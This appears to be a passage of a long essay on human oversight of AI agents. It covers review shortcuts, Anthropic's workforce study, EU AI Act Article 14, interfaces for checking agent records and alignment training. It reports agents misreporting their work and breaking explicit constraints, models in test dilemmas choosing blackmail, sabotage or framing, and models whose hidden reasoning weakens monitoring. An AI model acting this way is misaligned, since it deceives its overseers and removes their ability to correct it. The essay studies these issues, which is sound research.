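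Developers also had to review the code again after each repair, because the agent might have changed something else. Suppose a set of changes contains three defects and takes 30 minutes to read. A developer who reports the defects one at a time and rereads everything after each repair spends another 90 minutes reading, while one who reports all three together spends another 30. The earlier formula for the share of patching assumed that each fix takes a fixed amount of time, *r*, but here that time depends on the length of the output and on how people group the defects they report. Longer output could therefore increase the time spent on patching even if the number of errors stayed the same.

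### Four shortcuts in review

Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts that developers used to avoid reading everything. They checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries, file names and function names for anything odd. And they trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject well enough to judge its work.

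One developer reported releasing a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another said they gave the same prompt to two different agents and were more confident when the answers agreed. This precaution is reasonable if the agents make different mistakes, but not if they learned the same ones from similar training data.

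Trusting the plan is risky because breaking an explicit constraint was the most common fault in the logs of misaligned coding agents. Relying on tests is also risky, since the silent defects in the experiments were chosen because they passed the supplied checks. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They are probably right about the motive, and the incentive model shows why a sensible person might skip a check. But interviews can't measure how many errors each shortcut lets through, so they can't establish that the resulting review is good enough.

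One developer said that if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the product manager or designer wanted, nobody would need to read the code, and the agent could rewrite it from scratch whenever the requirements changed. People would then spend their time stating goals and reviewing tests, which is the opposite of what the composition claim predicts. That would be hard to guarantee, because Shankar and colleagues found that people work out some of their criteria by looking at outputs, so tests written beforehand will usually miss a few things that people want.

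### Managing agents at Anthropic

By 2026, some employers had AI doing much more than the small tasks those developers delegated. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company's workforce using employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, internal messages, a staff survey and 17 interviews. By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study, gives a ratio of 19 to one in research.

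These ratios depend on how the researchers counted. Park explains that they added up the time of all the subagents (agents that another agent starts), so ten subagents working at the same time for an hour count as ten hours. They assumed that each employee worked 40 hours a week instead of measuring it. An agent hour is also not equivalent to an hour of human work. Still, the ratio indicates roughly how thinly people's attention is spread. At six to one, an employee who only supervised would have ten minutes for each hour of agent work.

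Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to read everything the agents wrote. They converted the output of interactive sessions into words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the results for four groups of employees:

| Group | Hours to read one person's weekly agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
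|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

No engineer can read all of this, because the roughly 6.4 million words would take 424 hours at the assumed speed and a week has only 168. Much of the text is probably not worth reading, such as drafts that the agent replaced a minute later. An engineer who reads for ten hours a week covers about 2% of the text, and whether that is enough depends on which parts they read.

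Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that Claude sessions spent 80% of their elapsed time waiting for human input. At that rate, an employee with five sessions open would have, on average, one agent working and four waiting. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck.

However, the figure doesn't show that employees are overwhelmed, because an agent also waits while its user eats lunch, attends a meeting or thinks hard about what to ask for next. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent does little harm compared with a bad decision that somebody makes quickly to restart it.

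The interviews offer better evidence of strain. One employee spoke of "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". An engineer complained that agents ask for trivial help as urgently as they report emergencies, and compared this to hearing equal alarm about an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger. People in this position have to decide which request to answer before they can judge any of them. That is a monitoring task in Sheridan's sense, but it requires a view of which work matters most, and so at least some grasp of the goals.

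### Standing instructions and monitors

Anthropic's employees responded partly by doing more of what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". This covers writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning and reviewing for other agents, building dashboards and monitors, and documenting ways of working. For example, employees built an agent to sort other agents' requests and had agents review one another's output. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions, and its share was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%.

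Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, gives the 22% as a share of employees' time. According to Park, the figure comes from an automatic classifier that labelled 2,000 one-line summaries of chats as meta-work or not. That makes it a share of sessions, which can last two minutes or a whole afternoon, rather than a share of time. One-line summaries can also be ambiguous, since "reviewed the plan for the data pipeline" could describe managing an agent or ordinary engineering.

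Most of this work is neither goal setting nor simple error patching. Suppose an accountant has corrected an agent three times for reporting amounts in dollars and now writes a standing instruction to use euros. The instruction applies an old correction to every future report, but it doesn't fix a current error or request a new report. If the accountant had never thought about currencies before the first mistake, the instruction also records a requirement that the agent's errors helped reveal.

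A monitor determines which problems a person hears about, though it doesn't correct them. If it sends an alert for every payment above €10,000, fifty suspicious payments of €900 would pass without one. Whoever chose that threshold decided what counts as a problem, perhaps in a minute or by accepting a number that an agent suggested.

Other meta-work does fit the two categories. Writing the specification for a large job by several agents is mainly goal setting, and reviewing their output can be patching. The rise from 10% to 22% therefore can't be counted simply as growth in either goal setting or patching. It suggests that a third kind of work is growing, in which people arrange how agents will receive goals and how people will find out about errors.

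This also makes patching harder to measure. If the accountant's instruction takes 20 minutes to write and saves a two-minute correction in each later report, it makes up for that time after ten reports and saves a net three hours over the first hundred. The log shows fewer corrections, although the agent is no better than before. But if a client later wants dollars, the agent will keep using euros until somebody remembers the instruction.

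Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm fails also applies here. An employee who relies on a reviewing agent needs to know what it tends to miss, and can find out only by examining some of the work it has passed. Meta-work can direct people's attention to where it is most useful, but it can also put another layer between them and the work. Counting the sessions devoted to meta-work doesn't show which is happening.

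### More code and the same share of reversals

If people can read only a fraction of the output, the finished work should get worse, unless they read the right parts or the agents make few mistakes. Anthropic's code is a test of this because the company now produces much more of it. Park reports that commits per engineer rose to 5.1 times their level in December 2025. The researchers also compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not. They found that the adopters added much more code afterwards, but acknowledge that the timing of adoption was not random.

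Growth on this scale would strain any human reviewer. A reviewer who spends five hours a week on ten changes has half an hour for each. If the number of changes grows fivefold, that reviewer must either find another 20 hours a week or spend only six minutes on each change.

Yet the agents' code did not look worse than people's own. The researchers compared it with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and directory, and found no difference in how much of each people deleted within 90 days or reverted. This controls for the possibility that better programmers use agents more, but not for the choice of task, since people may keep the difficult parts for themselves.

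A reversal also happens only if somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the change rather than repair it, so less careful review could leave defects in place for longer without producing more reversals. And if developers keep reverting 2% of their changes while their output grows from 1,000 changes to 5,000, the number of reversals rises from 20 to 100. The comparison is evidence against a collapse in quality at Anthropic, but it doesn't measure the fraction of defects that people caught. The security scans of open-source projects gave a less favourable picture of code written almost entirely by agents.

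### Jobs reorganised around AI

The most interesting evidence on goals in Anthropic's study comes from a product design team that used to write short texts for the company's website, such as greetings. In spring 2026 the team began having AI write them, and its members moved on to writing prompts and evaluations, which test whether a model's output is good enough. This is a move towards goals, because they now define what a good text is, although somebody presumably still has to reject bad greetings.

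Hiring managers' priorities shifted in the same direction, with more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on technical expertise and the ability to carry out a plan. Employees' median time in meetings also rose 20% from the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the increase to the company's growth, but meeting time rose 16% even among technical staff who don't manage anyone. People could be spending more time deciding what to do, but the meetings could equally be about what an agent broke, and calendar data can't distinguish between the two.

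The share of junior people among new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Hochstein objects that senior engineers have to come from somewhere, and that a company that hires only for judgment depends on others to develop it. An earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, from August 2025, suggests how that development might suffer. Engineers reported moving towards higher-level work managing AI systems, and one said junior colleagues came with questions less often. If such conversations are how engineers learn to catch a silent defect or a misused fly, the loss of that knowledge would not show up in any measure of output for years.

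All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the agents. Bot Mutiny reports that outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing, since it appeared shortly before an expected stock market listing. A description of employees as "a thin layer atop a growing contingent of AI agents" is useful to a company that wants investors to believe in agents. The study's raw data are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. Findings that are less convenient for a seller, such as people's inability to keep up with their agents, are easier to believe. Anthropic's staff are also unusual. They get new models early, know them unusually well and feel what one of them called "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything, so a hospital or a town council with the same software might not see similar results for years.

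Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 other businesses, all of which use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. Their accounts make it less likely that the changes at Anthropic are peculiar to AI developers. The evidence is only partly independent, though, because three of the four researchers behind the workforce study also conducted this one, and the interviewees were customers talking to their supplier. The sample did not include companies that had tried agents and given up.

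Cawley's (2026) TechRadar article on the interviews quotes a description of one strategy as moving people's jobs "toward the tasks that AI can't yet accomplish". This is close to Bainbridge's complaint that automation leaves people with whatever the designer could not automate. What AI can't do keeps changing, so those tasks might be setting goals this year and something else next year, and a job defined this way gives its holder no lasting right to decide anything.

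Cawley also reports Anthropic's finding that workers can feel watched when leaders push AI on them, which may affect what they tell researchers. Workers whose managers count AI use have a reason to describe the new job as strategic, while those who resent the pressure have a reason to call it cleaning up after a machine. Dhanorkar and colleagues had a related problem. They worked for Microsoft, as did 12 of the 17 developers in their study, and developers at other companies were often reluctant to talk. Workers could describe the same corrections as stewardship or drudgery depending on who interviewed them.

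## Ways to keep people in charge of goals

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components of regulated products and systems used in fields such as education, employment and migration. The rule could cover software that ranks university applicants but would not cover a student's budgeting app. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

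The oversight rule, Article 14, does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed fields and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The EU set these later dates in an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The EU delayed the rule partly because the standards bodies had twice missed their deadline for the technical standards that companies would use to comply.

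### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider (the company that supplies the system) must enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table lists them, and its other two columns show a rough test of two narrow jobs against that list.

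| What the overseer must be able to do | Someone who only approves actions | Someone who only fixes outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Sees one action at a time | Learns mostly from visible failures |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Gets little feedback on wrong approvals | Gets no feedback on defects they miss |
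| Interpret its output correctly | Often lacks the context | Can do so for the parts they check |
| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | Can refuse an action | Can change an output |
| Intervene, or stop it safely | Can refuse at a prompt, but may have no way to stop it in between | May arrive after the damage |

A system that showed its overseer only a command and two buttons would probably not meet the Act's requirements, because the overseer couldn't understand its limits or interpret its output. Someone who fixes outputs is closer to what the Act describes, since the first ability it lists includes detecting and addressing anomalies. A person with good documentation, readable outputs and a working stop button could spend all their time patching errors and still have every ability the Act lists.

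These requirements cover what the system must make possible, so a provider could meet them even if the overseer approved everything without reading it. A separate article requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary skills and competence. Neither duty ensures that overseers will want to look for problems, which Sterz and colleagues count among the conditions for effective oversight.

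The list of abilities in Article 14 also leaves out influence over goals. Suppose a university's software ranks applicants mainly by school grades. An overseer who can move an unfairly ranked applicant up the ranking has the fourth ability, but Article 14 gives them no say in whether grades should matter more than interviews. It treats the system's intended purpose as fixed, and the overseer's role is to limit the risks of pursuing it. The university could therefore comply fully with the law even if its overseers had no influence over the goals.

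Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, and it requires providers to enable awareness of the bias but doesn't require them to reduce it. Awareness may achieve little, because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions did not prevent the bias. Much of the cause also lies with the deployer, who decides how many cases an overseer must get through in an hour. An earlier European Parliament opinion warned that people who trust AI too much miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills, but the final text doesn't repeat this explicit warning.

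Enforcement is also difficult. To prove that an overseer relied too heavily on a system, a regulator would need to know the right decision, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that many decisions have no answer anyone could check. They propose that the technical standards refer to current research on automation bias. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covered quality management.

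### Rebuild the agent or leave it alone

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better oversight requires different agents. They think current agents make people worse at overseeing them, because users must pursue their own goals, approve actions, judge outputs and foresee side effects while text arrives faster than they can read it. Their best evidence is the older research on complacency and lost skills. The evidence specific to generative AI is thinner, and includes developers' complaints about tedious reviewing and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. That study is weak evidence about whether those people would miss an agent's errors.

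They also describe how poor oversight could make the agents worse. Suppose tired reviewers approve short, fluent plans at once but send detailed plans back with questions. If developers train the agent using approval as a sign of success, it will learn to write short, fluent plans, which are harder to check. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop and do not measure it.

Usability researcher Nielsen (2025), in *When Humans Add Negative Value*, recommends nearly the opposite. Nielsen argues that people should keep agency, the decision to start a task, and increasingly leave judgment to machines. Judgment covers choosing methods and evaluating quality along the way. For a video, a person would decide which one to make and the AI would decide how to make it.

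Nielsen's evidence comes from other people's studies. In one, doctors diagnosed difficult cases correctly about 76% of the time with or without a chatbot, while the chatbot alone exceeded 92%. In another, an AI system detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI. The most relevant study for the effects of progress is a 2025 evaluation by OpenAI, in which doctors could improve on one model's medical answers but not on those of a model released some months later.

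These tasks have right answers, or at least answers that experts can grade, so they are better evidence for Nielsen's view of checking than for handing over every choice of method. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues already includes the fake-review experiment, so the two aren't independent evidence. Nielsen accepts that a person still helps when the AI makes serious errors that the person can recognise.

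Mitchell and colleagues answer a similar argument, that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They say this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. Supporters of Nielsen's position can reply that even an alert, rested overseer makes the result worse if the system's judgment is better than the overseer's. Nielsen adds that checks cost money, and that an overseer with no realistic chance of preventing a failure is there only to take the blame.

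The two positions reach different conclusions, but both reject having people routinely approve one action after another. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to specify which actions an agent may take alone, so that people can focus on the decisions that need their attention. Nielsen wants designers to decide in advance when an AI system must hand over to a person.

The disagreement is over what people lose when they stop judging the work. In the farm trial, Nielsen's rule would let the machine choose the productivity measure, even though that choice could decide the recommendation. Someone who sets a goal and never evaluates the results may also never find out what else they wanted. Nielsen's division of labour would work better if people kept judging whether they liked the results, even after they stopped checking them for errors.

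### Approving plans instead of actions

An agent can ask people to approve its whole plan instead of single actions. Users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, which suggests they take plans more seriously, but it is less certain that approving plans leads to better results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which involving users in planning did not help them trust the agent appropriately.

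Their first study suggests why. Twelve employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lets users edit its plan. One task was to calculate how much a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year would save with annual passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common fault was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which happened six times and was noticed by only three participants.

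A sensible plan for this task would be to look up both prices, multiply and compare. An overseer could reasonably approve it and still get a wrong answer, because the agent decided to guess a price only after it had started. The aquarium's prices also vary by day. Of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one only weekend prices. They couldn't have stated these requirements in advance without knowing that prices varied.

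Plan approval therefore protects the broad aim better than it protects the requirements. An agent could ask about each new choice as it arises. Participants liked the agent's clarifying questions, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking about everything would overburden people. Two participants wanted the questions grouped into one interruption.

### Finding errors in an agent's record

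Another remedy is to make it easier to see what an agent did. Magentic-UI keeps a record of its plan, actions, explanations and screenshots, which participants found long and repetitive. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three kinds of summary of such records in a second study with twelve participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first. The summaries were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a specification listing the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions.

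Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each format came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the gap. The participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the page.

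The third study tested an interface that was built around the specification and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with the ordinary record and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. The second and third rows of this table are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

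| Result | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface didn't help people catch any more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that nobody rejected any more. People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds sooner, though with so few participants this could be chance. Participants also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, which is worse than no effect because confident reviewers have less reason to look again.

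The green check marks beside completed requirements may explain the added confidence. The researchers wrote the lists by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a check mark even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. This flaw is realistic, since agents in the coding logs often misreported their own work. Participants could also use a browser and do the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the interfaces.

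The specification was disappointing as a way to find errors. It may be more useful for goals, though the study didn't measure that. A user who reads that the agent assumed the family lived outside Washington state learns about a choice they didn't know existed. Three participants disagreed with assumptions on the list and would have changed them for a task of their own, and some asked for a version in which editing an assumption would change what the agent did. Such an interface would turn part of the review into goal setting. A fair test would count both the unwanted assumptions people found and corrected and the wrong answers they caught.

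Any interface of this kind also needs a record that reflects how the agent reached its result, and newer models may make such records less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly. Ordinary users can't do that themselves, so they would need to rely on another automated report.

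### Hearing the person first, and both sides

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own view before seeing the agent's. This should reduce anchoring, and it leaves a written opinion to compare with the final decision. An analyst in the farm trial might have written "yield per hectare, because the cooperative is short of land" before opening the agent. If the report then used yield per unit of cost, the analyst and the board would see the change and could ask why.

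The available evidence suggests that taking a side first offers limited protection, since most analysts who did so still switched when the agent disagreed. But the trial didn't randomly assign anyone to commit first, and those analysts stated their views in conversation with the agent, which could then argue against them. A written commitment might work better, or it might make people cling to a poor first idea. Committing first also can't help with choices the person doesn't know exist.

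An agent could instead argue for both options, which the agent in the farm trial rarely did. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose that, for consequential actions, the agent offer several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies also asked to see alternatives.

This remedy seems well suited to deferral because it gives people a choice even when neither option is a mistake. It would be easy to test by repeating the farm trial with an agent that must present both cases at equal length. If the agent's assigned preference then moved choices by 20 percentage points instead of 72, the second argument would have restored much of the analysts' influence. The agent would still choose which two options to present, and the one presented first might keep an advantage. People would also have twice as much to read, so it makes sense to reserve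 this remedy for choices that could change the result.

Both remedies add work that people may not welcome. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users like systems less when those systems reduce overreliance. Prompts meant to make people think harder during AI-assisted writing also had mixed results, so how a prompt is worded can matter as much as whether to interrupt.

### Planted failures and automated checks

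Planted errors can measure attention as well as reward it. Mitchell and colleagues propose inserting known errors into an agent's output and responding to misses with a break, a change of task or retraining. The experiment with dangerous commands shows that planted errors can reveal inattention in people who approve nearly everything, but it did not test whether knowing about them keeps reviewers alert. The closest evidence is that programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more silent defects right after a blatant one, but this finding rests on very few people.

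An employer can't learn much about one reviewer from a handful of planted errors. Suppose a good reviewer catches 80% of errors and a poor one catches 40%. If each reviewer gets five planted errors and the employer retrains anyone who misses at least two, the rule will pick out 91% of poor reviewers but also 26% of good ones. With 20 planted errors and retraining for anyone who misses at least eight, it will pick out 98% of poor reviewers and only 3% of good ones. The larger test is much fairer, but somebody has to invent 20 harmless errors that resemble real ones and make sure none remain in the finished work.

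Most planted errors would test whether reviewers can patch mistakes. To test whether reviewers still keep their goals in mind, an employer could plant output that breaks a requirement they had written, such as an endlessly scrolling list when they had asked for separate pages. The program would work, so only someone who remembered and cared about the requirement would object. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers might use the results in performance reviews, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without overseeing any better.

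Automated checks could free people's attention by handling properties that need no human judgment, such as whether a command would delete files outside the project. Anthropic's automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did, so this is the best-supported remedy for that kind of error. The experiment didn't test whether people then spend the freed time on goals. They might review the plan more carefully, run more agents or stop work earlier. The check marks in the Magentic-UI study also suggest that signs of successful verification can make people too confident about everything else.

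Mitchell and colleagues want people to practise the underlying work regularly without AI, much as Bainbridge wanted operators to spend part of each shift on manual control. This part of their advice conflicts most directly with Nielsen's, because it keeps people doing tasks that a machine may do better. Such practice is easiest to justify where knowledge of the work helps people choose requirements. The biologists who study how flies walk need to know how to average a measurement, even if they never again write the code for it, because otherwise they can't tell the agent what would count as an answer.

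### Correcting a model or teaching it principles

Developers face a similar choice when they train a model. They can correct one kind of failure at a time, or they can state principles and try to teach the reasons behind them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of these approaches on older Claude models. The tests placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

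The most direct correction was to train the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI system declined to misbehave, but this reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. When the example answers also reasoned about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training data. The reasoning therefore mattered even when the training scenarios closely resembled the test.

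But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes the symptom developers could have detected and leaves most of the problem in place. Bainbridge had the same worry about automatic controllers that hide faults.

In another set of training examples, the user rather than the AI faced an ethically difficult situation. The user asked for advice, and the model gave a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on about 3 million tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word) of this advice improved test results as much as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like cases. The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's broader alignment assessment.

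The advice worked only if the answers were good. Claude drafted each answer and then revised it against the relevant part of the constitution. Without the revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. People had written the principles, and the model did most of the work of turning them into examples, which is close to the division of labour that Nielsen recommends. This worked because the principles were detailed enough to revise against, which means people had already done a lot of goal setting.

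These results come from one company's smaller models and a limited set of tests, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. There is also evidence that training against a specific failure can reduce it in situations the training didn't cover. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The best methods also reduced the targeted failures on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against and in audits with longer conversations. However, reducing deception on new tests is less demanding than improving a model's character in general.

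Teaching models principles has not solved the problem either. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers who state principles still have to look for situations where the model doesn't follow them. Some of these failures will be plain defects to correct, but an unexpected case can also show that the principle was badly worded or incomplete. Developers then have to decide again what they want the model to do.
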